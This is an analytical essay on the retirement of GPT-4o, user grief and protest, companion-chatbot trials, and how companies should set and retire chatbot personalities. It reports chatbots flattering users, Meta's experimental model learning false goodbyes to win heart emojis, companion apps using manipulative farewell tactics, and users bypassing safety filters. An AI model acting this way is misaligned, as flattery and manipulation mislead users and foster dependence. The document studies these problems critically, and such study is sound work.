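Many protesters said GPT-4o had helped them, and some explained how. Lin (2025), in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, collected posts from Reddit, X and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu in the week after the model disappeared. A neurodivergent user described the value of "having a space that adapts to your brain, not the other way around". Others posted the two models' answers to the same question side by side to show that GPT-4o understood nuanced requests better.

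Lin objects to the way people explained such accounts away. In an interview on 8 August, Altman described the resistance as a wish for a "yes man". Some of GPT-5's supporters on Reddit said its critics did no real work with ChatGPT or were so lonely that they had turned to a machine. Lin thinks a sudden end was bound to disrupt the emotional lives of people who had built these relationships into them, so the tears did not necessarily show whether the attachment was healthy.

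Lin's article, a short ethnography built from striking posts, shows that some people valued GPT-4o for reasons other than flattery, but it can't show how many were better off for using it. If the benefit was real, people who kept a warm model should be doing better than similar people who lost it, and the difference should last after the initial upset passes. Those who lost the model should also still want it back after a few months without it, knowing what it had done for them.

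Trials have not found such a benefit so far. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The Replika group's social health and relationships did not change significantly compared with the other group's. In the larger British trial by Kirk and colleagues, talking with a chatbot for four weeks brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health.

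A defender of GPT-4o could fairly reply that the researchers gave a chatbot to people recruited from the general public, whereas the protesters had found one for themselves and kept it because it seemed to help. A migraine drug would also look useless in a trial of people who mostly don't get migraines. The average effect can be zero even if a few people benefit a lot, particularly if others are made slightly worse off.

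Guingrich and Graziano found signs that people responded differently. Participants with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. But this measure covered only the size of the impact, not whether it was good or bad. The researchers also did not assign anyone to see Replika as humanlike, so something else about the participants could explain the link.

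A fairer test would recruit people who say that a particular model helps them, switch half to another model, and track everyone's mood, sleep and work for six months. Until someone runs that test, the evidence is against a large benefit for the average user but doesn't rule out a real benefit for some of the people who protested.

### A dependence that the product created

Kirk and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a chatbot's manner can create attachment. They took one of Meta's Llama models and found a direction in its internal calculations that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction. The friendly versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user. The team randomly assigned each person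 in the four-week trial to one version. Another 1,506 people each had a single conversation with one version.

The researchers borrowed a distinction from addiction psychology between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker may badly want a cigarette and hardly enjoy it. In the trial, people's enjoyment of the friendly versions declined over the month, but their attachment did not, and they became more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future.

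On a 100-point scale, people who talked to the friendly versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those who talked to the distant ones. They also felt about 10 points better understood. Over the month, sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the friendly ones. The feeling of being understood fell. Participants rated the friendly and distant versions as about equally helpful, with a difference of 0.2 points.

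Because people were randomly assigned a version, the chatbot's manner must have caused these differences. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier can expect more people to be sad when they lose it, whether or not it benefited them. Attachment was greatest with moderately friendly versions, not the most effusive ones. By the team's measure, the typical model released in 2025 was also mildly friendly.

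Sadness at parting still falls well short of dependence. People may be sad when a good evening class ends. Most of the rise also came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in a healthy human relationship while attachment deepens. They were concerned because participants felt less understood as they became more attached. But these participants talked for five or ten minutes at a time, on subjects the researchers had set, so their experience may not resemble that of someone who chose to confide in GPT-4o every night for a year.

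OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied dependence on GPT-4o itself. OpenAI says they wanted to find out how features such as the model's personality affect loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, one for each combination of medium (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and subject (personal, impersonal or whatever the participant liked).

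The team found that the assigned voice or subject had no significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, dependence on the chatbot or compulsive use of it. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four, whichever group they were in.

An earlier version from March 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. That analysis compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot, even though the voices had led people to spend more time with it. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can create a difference or hide one, so the revised finding of no effect is safer to rely on.

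The link with heavy use is harder to interpret, because the researchers did not assign anyone to talk more. ChatGPT may have made heavy users lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted for how lonely everyone was at the start, but that would not account for someone whose marriage broke down in the second week and who then felt lonelier and talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall falls in loneliness and in contact with other people could have been due to the holidays or the season.

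Few of the trial's participants used GPT-4o as heavily as the people who grieved for it. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. Most people can evidently use GPT-4o briefly every day without becoming dependent on it, but the trial can't show what happens to those who talk to it for hours.

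If dependence fully explained the protests, many protesters should eventually be glad to be free of the model, as former smokers often are. Researchers have not yet followed them for long enough to find out. Most users gave up the old versions easily, so any strong dependence must have affected a small share of them. Few Replika users switched back on the first day they could, and by January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day.

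Dependence on a chatbot would not prove that it was bad for its users. People depend on their glasses and would be upset if someone took them away. The comparison with addiction holds only if the chatbot also harmed its users or benefited them less and less over time, and whether either happened to GPT-4o's most devoted users remains unknown.

### Lost choice and ordinary dislike of change

Some protesters said their objection was to having no say. Using word lists, Lai found an explicit complaint about lost choice in only about 5 per cent of posts, which she treats as a lower bound. If choice was the main issue, the anger should subside once people can choose, even if few use the option. Much of it did subside after OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, an option to go back reduced mourning by about a quarter when a companion had turned cold.

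But giving people back the choice also gives them back the old model, so neither result shows which of the two they cared about. A better test would offer them a choice that does not include the old model. OpenAI unintentionally came close to this in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities and people kept asking for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, since the new personalities were unfamiliar, but a protest only about choice should have eased at least a little when OpenAI offered one.

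The protests may also just reflect a dislike of change. Lai cites research showing that forcing a new interface on people can cause stress, hostile comments and threats to quit, because users lose familiarity and control. Letting people opt in reduces the hostility. Campaigns against social media companies over redesigned feeds and withdrawn features long predate chatbots. On this view, GPT-4o's users would have complained about almost any replacement and got used to it within weeks.

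This fits the protests over GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT's voices, and probably much of the irritation in the first days of GPT-5. It fits other evidence badly, because people seem to mind some changes far more than others. Of the five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, only the one that made it more flattering caused a comparable backlash. Replika's users did not become more negative after the update of June 2023, and people in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues did not much mourn a companion whose language skills had improved.

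The duration of the protest also counts against the view that it was ordinary dislike of change. Some supporters of GPT-4o were still posting seven months after they first lost it. Someone who holds that view could reply that these were a few thousand people, and that the much larger crowd of August 2025 had stopped posting long before.

Both sides of that argument may be right about different people. Dislike of change and loss of choice may explain many of the complaints in the first week, and OpenAI could address those by giving notice, making the router work and offering a menu of models. But they don't explain why some people kept grieving. For those people, the main question is how much GPT-4o was helping them and how much they had come to depend on it, and it could have helped someone who also depended on it.

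### What flattering answers do to the people who like them

If people want answers that are bad for them, giving them what they want is harder to justify. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, is the most direct test of whether they do. In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, the team studied people asking a chatbot about a quarrel.

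In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four situations from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is to blame. In each case, the voters had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either supported what they had done or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

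Participants rated themselves and the chatbot mostly on seven-point scales. Compared with people who got critical answers, those who got supportive ones responded as follows:

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
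| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

Participants also rated the supportive answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and in the live chat, those who received them were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read supportive ones.

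These results confirm that people may prefer an answer that makes them behave worse. They don't quite show that people prefer flattery to honesty, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Participants in the live chat got a chatbot that either took their side or condemned them, and unsurprisingly they preferred the first. Many people would probably have liked a chatbot that asked what the other person might have been feeling and then gave an honest opinion.

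The live chat is also harder to interpret because nobody had judged the real conflicts that participants discussed. In the imagined conflicts, the voters' verdict gives some reason to think that participants who felt they were in the right were mistaken. But the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous situations in the live chat, so some participants may have done nothing wrong, in which case it was the critical chatbot that distorted their judgement. The experiment establishes that a chatbot can raise or lower people's opinion of themselves, but not how often the supportive one moved it in the wrong direction.

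For anyone designing a chatbot's character, the most useful result may be Cheng and colleagues' finding that a reply's tone made no significant difference to whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends. They compared warm, informal replies with neutral ones. Whether the reply took the person's side did make a difference. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warmer also makes it agree more, so warmth and agreement are hard to separate in practice. If a company could separate them, Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a warm tone by itself would do little to make people surer they were right or less willing to make amends.

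Participants were also bad at noticing the flattery. They often described the supportive chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and according to the 2025 version of the paper, they did so about as often as other participants described the critical chatbot that way. Their ratings therefore reflect what they wanted when they believed they were getting an impartial opinion. At the end of the live chat, the researchers told everyone that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance. A future study could easily ask for the ratings again at that point, which would come closer to measuring a considered preference.

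### When the product has helped to form the preference

Someone who has talked to GPT-4o every night for a year judges GPT-5 by standards partly learned from GPT-4o. They are used to long, affectionate replies, so a short one now seems cold. If OpenAI asks them which model is better, its own product has already influenced their answer. Kirk and colleagues found that, within a month, talking to a friendly chatbot made people more interested in having one.

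The philosopher Jon Elster discusses a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). People adjust what they want to what they can get, without deciding to and usually without noticing, like the fox in the fable that concludes the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster calls the resulting wants adaptive preferences. They make it hard to judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, because people with few options may have learned to want very little.

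Unlike the fox in Elster's argument, the protesters went on wanting something they could no longer have. Some of the people who stopped asking for GPT-4o have more in common with the fox. By January 2026 nearly all of ChatGPT's users were on newer models, which OpenAI took as a sign that they had moved on. Many had probably found something better, but others may have decided that GPT-4o wasn't so special once they saw that OpenAI meant to withdraw it. Elster's argument therefore gives no reason to trust contented users more than angry ones.

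People can also come to want a trait in a chatbot because they have too few people to turn to. Lin quotes a Xiaohongshu user who had noticed that even those who cared about them sometimes looked tired, and who wrote, "Only 4o can respond to me at any moment." Someone with close friends nearby might value constant availability less. If this user's preference comes from having nobody to call at night, removing the chatbot would leave them with neither a chatbot nor a person to talk to, and making it more affectionate would not give them anyone to call.

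Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning partly by testing whether the change in preference reverses. A person who moves from the country to a city and comes to prefer city life may have learned what cities have to offer. If they move back and soon prefer the country again, they were probably only getting used to wherever they lived. OpenAI could have run a similar test before February 2026 by switching willing subscribers between GPT-4o and a newer model for a month at a time. Subscribers who came to prefer whichever model they were using would have adapted, while those who still preferred GPT-4o after using both would have had a much stronger claim that it suited them better.

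In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers experiences, such as having a child, that people can't properly imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. She also imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all say it is wonderful and that they would never go back, but they now have vampires' tastes. A human can't rely on their enthusiasm to decide whether to join them, or on their own disgust, which would disappear once they became a vampire.

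Using ChatGPT for spreadsheets changes few people's lives, but Paul's problem is serious for someone who came to regard GPT-4o as a partner. Critics who have never felt such an attachment may not understand what it gives people, and people who have felt it may no longer be able to judge whether they should have formed it. Neither group's impressions can settle the question for the other.

Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Most GPT-4o users never faced attachment as a choice. They opened ChatGPT to get help with an essay or a rash, the attachment grew over hundreds of conversations, and OpenAI then decided when it would end. Under Paul's approach, companies should do more before the attachment forms, such as telling new users of a companion app that many people become attached and that the character may change.

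An obvious reply is that human friendships also shape what people want. Someone may learn from a friend to like jazz or being teased, and then find other company dull. People don't discount a widow's grief because her marriage produced it. If preferences shaped by relationships were worthless, hardly any preferences would be worth respecting.

The reply is right that a preference isn't discredited because it formed in a relationship, but it matters how the relationship shaped it. Friends usually want something for each other besides another conversation, and they get bored, disagree and sometimes say it's time to go home. A company may train a chatbot on the approval of millions of strangers, and the chatbot then learns to do whatever gets approval. Meta's experimental chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving, because goodbyes attracted heart emojis. A friend who deliberately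 used false goodbyes to get affection would be manipulating people.

Some human friends flatter and manipulate, and a chatbot could in principle have better habits than they do. So the useful distinction is between influences that someone would still accept after learning how they worked and influences they would resent, rather than between people and machines. For example, someone can go on liking jazz after finding out that a friend introduced them to it in the hope that they would enjoy it, but they will probably think less of a chatbot's praise if they find out that it calls every business plan brilliant.

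### Counting users and weighing what they lose

Suppose a company has 1,000 users and must choose one default personality for all of them. Of these, 900 prefer a concise chatbot, but only slightly, by 1 unit each. The other 100 prefer a warm one by 12 units each. The units are invented and stand for how much each person cares. The right choice depends on how the company counts:

| How the company decides | Support for concise | Support for warm | Result |
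|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 900 votes | 100 votes | Concise |
| Adding up how much people care | 900 units | 1,200 units | Warm |
| Counting posts, if only people with more than 10 units at stake write one | 0 posts | 100 posts | Warm |
| Adding up, but halving the warm group's units because the product created some of their attachment | 900 units | 600 units | Concise |

Nobody in the example changes their mind from one row to the next. A reader would misjudge what is at stake by looking only at the posts, which make support for warmth look unanimous, or only at the vote, which makes it look as if hardly anyone minded.

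Adding up how much people care seems the fairest method, but there is no agreed unit for comparing one person's disappointment with another's. If a company announces that it will decide based on people's ratings of how much they care, people have a strong reason to exaggerate. Willingness to pay is harder to fake, but it gives more weight to people with more money. OpenAI relied mainly on how many people used GPT-4o, which is closer to counting votes than to measuring how much each person cares.

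Loss aversion complicates the comparison further. Suppose the 100 would each gain 6 units from a warm chatbot if they had never had one, but would each lose 12 if the company took it away. Before launch, the concise version has the larger total benefit, 900 units to 600. After a year with a warm default, keeping the warm version has the larger benefit, 1,200 to 900. The company could therefore be right to launch the concise version, and also right to keep the warm one if it had launched that instead. A protest against withdrawing the warm version would then give no reason to choose warmth for the next product.

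### Whether anyone may discount a preference

The result in the last row of the table depends on how much the company discounts the group's units. Warm still wins if the discount is less than a quarter, and concise wins if it is more. The decision to halve the units therefore determines the result, and it needs a better justification than that the product had some influence.

The discount also has to apply to everyone, because a company that discounts only the preferences it finds strange or embarrassing is taking sides. The 900 may like short answers partly because years of using search engines and office software have made them impatient. If the company halves their units as well, the totals are 450 and 600, and the warm style wins again.

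Giving less weight to a user's preference is easiest to defend when the preference rests on a mistake. If someone values a chatbot's opinion because they think it is impartial, and would stop valuing it if they learned that the chatbot agrees with everyone, they want an impartial opinion. Discounting their current preference respects what they would want if they were well informed. The same could apply to a user who stays up late because they believe their companion suffers when they log off. It would not apply to someone who understands what GPT-4o is, doesn't take its praise at face value, and enjoys talking to it anyway.

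Even a justified discount is only a reason not to give new users a character that would create the same attachment in them. It is a much weaker reason to ignore people who are already attached, because they will suffer just as much whatever caused the attachment. If the company caused it, the company arguably owes them more care, just as a doctor who has prescribed an addictive drug shouldn't stop it overnight. Luka restored the old Replika only for existing users, which fits this reasoning.

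Companies are badly placed to decide how much to discount their own users' attachment. OpenAI saved computing power by retiring GPT-4o, so it had a reason to give little weight to the remaining users' attachment. A company that sells companionship by subscription has the opposite interest, and can call every attachment an authentic choice as long as customers keep paying. Either company might reach the right answer, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

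Users are better placed than the company to judge how far to discount their preference for a chatbot, provided they know how the company trained it and have had some time away from it. People discount their own preferences when they delete an app that they enjoy too much. Researchers could ask former users of GPT-4o after six months whether they still want it back and whether they would recommend it to a friend in the same position. Some would probably say no, and their answers would be a far better reason to discount the preference than a guess by OpenAI.

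A regulator can limit a product without ruling on whose wants are authentic. The Italian authority acted against Replika over children and personal data, and never had to decide whether an adult's love for a chatbot was genuine. Courts hearing the lawsuits over GPT-4o will also look for evidence of harm. Harm is difficult to prove, but there are established ways of arguing about it, and there are none for showing whether half of someone's attachment came from the product or only a fifth. In the example, a discount of a fifth leaves warm ahead by 960 to 900.

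## Ways to choose, change and retire a personality when users disagree

If 900 of a chatbot's users mildly prefer a concise manner and 100 badly want a warm one, the company has to disappoint somebody only while everyone gets the same chatbot. It could instead let people adjust the manner, choose between models, keep an old model for a while or take their companion elsewhere. None of these options suits everyone, and some cost much more than others:

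| Option | What users get | What it costs the company | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One default for all | A chatbot that works without any setup | Little, with one model to run and test | People with strong minority tastes get nothing |
| A default with personality settings | Control over tone, length and friendliness | Testing many combinations | Settings can't reproduce a particular model |
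| Several models to choose from | Larger differences in voice and ability | Computing power and safety tests for each model | Many people never open the menu |
| Legacy access for existing users | The chatbot they already know | Running an old model for a shrinking group | It usually ends, and old faults stay in service |
| Export to another service | Their records and a chance to start again | Little, apart from lost customers | A different model has to play the old character |
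| Release of the old weights | A copy that nobody can withdraw | Control over the model and its secrets | Few people can run it, and safety updates stop |

### Comparing the options

Many people never change a default, so a company that offers settings still has to decide what those people get. New users may not know that a chatbot can flatter them or that they might become attached to it. That is a reason to make the default candid and offer the most affectionate personalities only to people who ask for them. Even ordinary friendliness can affect attachment, since Kirk and colleagues found that users became most attached to moderately friendly versions.

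OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a base style and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use. This is cheap compared with running another model, but it creates more combinations to test. For example, six styles with three levels each of warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use would make 162 combinations, and excessive flattery could go unnoticed in one that few people choose. Settings also don't satisfy people who want a specific model, as OpenAI found in August 2025.

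A menu of models gives more choice to users who care about personality, because each model has its own vocabulary, humour and habits. It is less useful to someone who only wants help with a letter and doesn't know which model to pick. A company can serve both groups by keeping older models behind a setting, as OpenAI did in August 2025.

Legacy access best addresses the harm that protesters describe. It helps people who already have something to lose, and lets the company give newcomers a different default. Luka's rule suits this purpose better than OpenAI's because it depended on when people had joined, not on whether they paid. An option to go back also reduced mourning in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. But legacy access often only postpones the loss. GPT-4o's supporters got six more months with the model, and some may have become more attached to it during that time.

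Under all four arrangements, the company can still reverse its decision. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange argues that a relationship with a companion chatbot has three parties, because the provider controls what the companion is. Friends change too, but no third party can change a friend's personality overnight. Only export and the release of weights take some of this power from the provider.

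Export is already possible in some cases. Do and colleagues report that Inflection gave users tools to save their conversation history when it turned from its chatbot Pi towards business products. Users of other chatbots have manually copied chat logs, memories and character descriptions into a rival service. One told a Reddit community, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid."

Whether export works depends on what the user thinks the companion is. If they think it is a name, a character and a shared history, most of it can be moved. Another Reddit user, who had "an entire AI family" in GPT-4o, decided that the family would keep its memories in GPT-5 but would not be the same beings. Export can't help that person. It may still help users who never move, because a company has more reason to listen to customers who could leave. Wu cites research on other online services arguing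 that people who can't take their data with them have less power to negotiate when a service changes.

Releasing the weights would preserve the model itself, though not the system prompt or memories around it. This makes most sense when a company is closing and nobody else will run the product. Embodied, which made a children's robot called Moxie, took a similar step when its funding collapsed, introducing OpenMoxie, a project meant to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers. The case for releasing GPT-4o is weaker, because OpenAI could not add safeguards to the copies, and anyone with the weights could train away the existing ones.

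### What users should be able to adjust

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for feedback on their first novel. On a warm setting, it might praise the dialogue before mentioning that the plot stalls in chapter four, while on a blunt setting it might start with the plot. It shouldn't say on either setting that the book is ready for publishers if it isn't. The writer could reasonably ask to hear only what works, since leaving out criticism at their request doesn't deceive them. But if they then ask whether to quit their job to write, the chatbot should tell them that the plot stalls.

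The response to a crisis should also stay fixed, because people choose settings in one state of mind and may need help in another. Someone who picked a sarcastic personality on a good day can't be expected to change it before writing that they have taken an overdose. This argument applies when a user is in danger, but not in every sad conversation.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and says users can adapt it. The Decoder quotes the same version of the spec as asking for "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". According to Georgetown Law, the spec also told models to "politely push back" when a request conflicts with established principles. Two months later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that praised nearly everything.

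OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Since September 2025 the highest level has been "root", and neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override rules at that level. In October 2025, OpenAI placed at this level its guidance against language that "could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant". A ChatGPT user can therefore ask for more warmth but cannot switch off the rule against encouraging dependence. The latest revision, from August 2026, clarifies which relationships with the chatbot are appropriate for teenagers.

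Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, reaches similar conclusions but relies more on explaining its reasons than on ranking rules. It asks Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about someone is. Claude may give emotional support, but should care whether the person has other sources of it. The constitution rules out flattery and even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. It says Claude should always offer basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has instructed.

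These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models can fall short. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. One of its three goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, so users may wonder whether a restriction protects them or the company. It can do both, but the company should say which purpose it had in mind.

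A warmth setting is also harder to separate from honesty than the example of the novel suggests, because training a model to be warmer tends to make it less accurate. Prompting for warmth usually does less damage, which is a reason to prefer it. A company should still test accuracy and sycophancy at every level of warmth it offers, and cap the setting where errors start to rise.

Adults can reasonably choose sexual content because it involves neither honesty nor a crisis. OpenAI's rules require the model to refuse sexualised roleplay with users aged 13 to 17. An erotic roleplay setting therefore depends on the quality of the age check, which was Replika's weakness in Italy.

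How a chatbot responds to a goodbye matters commercially. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* describes an audit in which more than a third of leading companion apps' replies to a farewell used manipulative tactics, such as protesting that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these tactics kept people talking after they had said goodbye, but out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so a company can't defend such replies as something users like. Someone writing a soap opera with a jealous lover may ask for a scene like that, but chatbots shouldn't reply this way by default.

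OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says its models' answers should benefit the user, not increase the company's revenue or the time people spend on the product. That is the right aim for a company that sells subscriptions, but outsiders can't verify that OpenAI follows it without seeing what the company rewards in training.

### How to end a relationship with a chatbot

*"Death" of a Chatbot* contains the most detailed proposals for ending relationships with chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected posts from five Reddit communities, including those for Character.AI and Replika, and kept 307,717 after discarding deleted and empty ones. A language model flagged 86,551 as possibly describing the end or disruption of such a relationship. This is probably far too many, because the researchers read a random sample of 500 posts themselves and found that only a tenth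 were about this. They then analysed about 800 posts closely, stopping when two rounds in a row produced no new ideas.

Most of the attached users they describe saw the companion as separate from the company's technology. Those who believed the company was withholding an intact companion tried to rescue it, some of them repeatedly, by reloading old conversations, rewriting prompts or getting around safety filters. One user kept feeding saved letters and memories into new chats, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction. Users who believed the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over. Those who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to move on most easily.

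Part of this pattern may come from why people post. People who want to fix a companion ask for help, which shows they think it can be fixed, while people who have accepted the loss write farewells. The researchers acknowledge this, and they did not follow individuals over time. The most attached users may also be the least willing to believe that a loss is final. If so, believing it can be reversed would not be what keeps them trying.

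The finding seems to conflict with the experiment in which people mourned less when they could go back to the old version. The difference may be that those participants imagined an option that worked, while many of the Reddit users could only hope for one. If so, a company should either restore the old version or say plainly that it is gone. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 but left users unsure how long it would stay.

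Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four design principles. The first is closure instead of ambiguous loss, psychologist Pauline Boss's term for a loss that people can neither confirm nor rule out. Companies would make endings explicit and let users begin them. The second is restoration instead of rumination, which means making room for grief while helping people turn to other things. The third is practice instead of artificial intimacy, with roleplay clearly marked as rehearsal for talking to people. The fourth is relatedness instead of dependency, with the chatbot encouraging users to contact friends and family.

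To illustrate these principles, the team designed a companion that looks like a small cloud, because people know that clouds don't last. On one screen, it offers to end the relationship after the user contacts a friend. On another, it helps the user write a message to a real person. Nobody has tested whether these designs help.

The first two principles apply to any chatbot that is about to change. The other two would turn a companion app into a kind of social training, which many customers have not asked for. For a person with no friend to message, a cloud that congratulates them and then leaves might be as painful as a cold update, a problem the researchers recognise. They also found that endings went better when users chose them, which is in some tension with one of their designs, where the chatbot proposes the ending.

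Their more practical advice is to run old and new models side by side during a change, let companions mention the change in conversation beforehand, and allow users to export their records in open formats. Exports could feed the cycle of failed rescues they describe, since people reload saved conversations. Companies still shouldn't withhold the records for that reason, because many people will want them as a keepsake, but they should avoid suggesting that a transcript can bring a companion back.

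The simplest measure is to warn users in advance. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Time to Say Goodbye* with 26 people, whose interactions with an AI companion ended either suddenly or after advance notice. People who got the notice felt significantly less loss, and the difference was clearest in their sadness. The warning reduced the sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations among those who had bonded strongly with the companion and by 0.81 among the others.

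Both effects are large, but with 26 participants, each of the four groups can have had only six or seven people, so the true figures could be very different. The researchers also report that the warning had no negative commercial impact, but a trial of this size would detect only a very large one. The participants had also met the companion in an experiment, so they were not losing a companion they had talked to for a year.

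Evidence from real disruptions is less encouraging about notice alone. Do and colleagues judged that companies had failed to give adequate notice in 20 of the 30 cases they studied and had given no practical help in 22. Poor notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction on Reddit. Afterwards, the odds of a post expressing depression rose by about 1.4 per cent more per day where notice had been poor, but that estimate is compatible with no effect. The immediate rise in loneliness was larger where companies had given no practical help.

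Advance notice may matter mainly when people can act on it. Soulmate's users had about a week's warning but no way to keep their companions. The researchers grouped export tools, refunds, farewell conversations and continued access as practical help, so their results can't show which is most useful.

### Promises about retirement

Software companies have long faced a similar problem when they withdraw tools that other programs depend on. Wu cites research recommending that companies first mark a tool as deprecated, tell developers what to use instead, and remove it only later. Developers can then plan for the removal if they know when it will happen.

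Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement of GPT-4o but did not say how much, and users got 15 days. OpenAI has mostly given longer notice since then but has not committed to a minimum. Under its rule of usually retiring models "two generations back," users can predict which model is likely to go next, but not when.

In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o to a dated model on the API, which would have given developers a fixed copy. Wu reports that OpenAI has not done so, although it removed the undated version in February 2026. With a dated model, the GPT-4o that many supporters wanted would have stayed available.

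Anthropic made a more specific commitment in November 2025, pledging to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. There is no public sign that it has broken the pledge, though outsiders cannot verify this. Preserving the weights does not give users access to a model, but it keeps a later restoration possible. The pledge would lapse if Anthropic closed, so it would not protect users from a shutdown like Soulmate's.

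Users could check the company's promise if it included a minimum period, such as 90 days for any model that had been a default, and the conditions that could shorten it. The company could fairly shorten the period because of an urgent danger to users, but not to free computing power, which it can plan for.

### Objections to choice and restoration

Giving users more choice lets vulnerable people choose a chatbot that harms them. Someone who is becoming delusional may prefer the most agreeable model because it agrees with them. Fixed rules on honesty and on handling crises reduce this risk for personality settings, but they help less with an old model whose training has already made it prone to flattery.

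A single default does not protect people from this either. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for more than a year, so vulnerable users got it without choosing it. Removing a model can also send people to a service with weaker safeguards, and some have already moved their companions elsewhere. A company can limit the risk by closing old models to new users and teenagers and offering help when a conversation shows signs of danger. These measures won't protect everyone, so the case for letting users choose depends on how much harm remains.

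Restoring a model after a protest may also teach users to protest. They might then fight every update, and the loudest group would get its way over people who are content or too busy to post. This is a real drawback, but it would be perverse to leave a mistake in place just to discourage complaints. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o without notice and replaced it with a model that was malfunctioning, which was reason enough to reverse the decision even if nobody had protested.

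A company can avoid rewarding protest by deciding in advance what users will get. If everyone automatically kept access to the old version for six months after the default changed, nobody would need to campaign for it, and campaigning would not extend the period. The company could also say beforehand how many regular users would justify a longer period. In February 2026, OpenAI refused to restore GPT-4o a second time, which shows that a company that gives way once can still refuse later.

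Keeping an old model available also costs money. Suppose a company pays $1 million a month for this, however few people use the model. That is $2 each for 500,000 users, but $200 each for 5,000. At some point it is unreasonable to expect everyone else to pay, and the company can charge the remaining users what the model costs, although poorer users would then lose their companions first. OpenAI came close to this when it limited GPT-4.5 to subscribers paying $200 a month.

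Charging more does not fix an old model's faults. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company retired it, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). OpenAI could make it safer by changing the system prompt or routing risky conversations elsewhere, but each change would remove some of what its users wanted to keep.

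How much a fault matters depends partly on whether users can see it. People can allow for a model that is bad at maths or has no information about the past year, and a company can reasonably let them accept those limits to keep a personality they like. Flattery is harder to allow for, because the people most affected by it tend to think the model's answers are fair. A warning in the model menu would help some of them, but it probably wouldn't help a person whose delusions the model confirms. If a company can't find another way to protect such people, it has good reason to retire the model, even though others will grieve for it.
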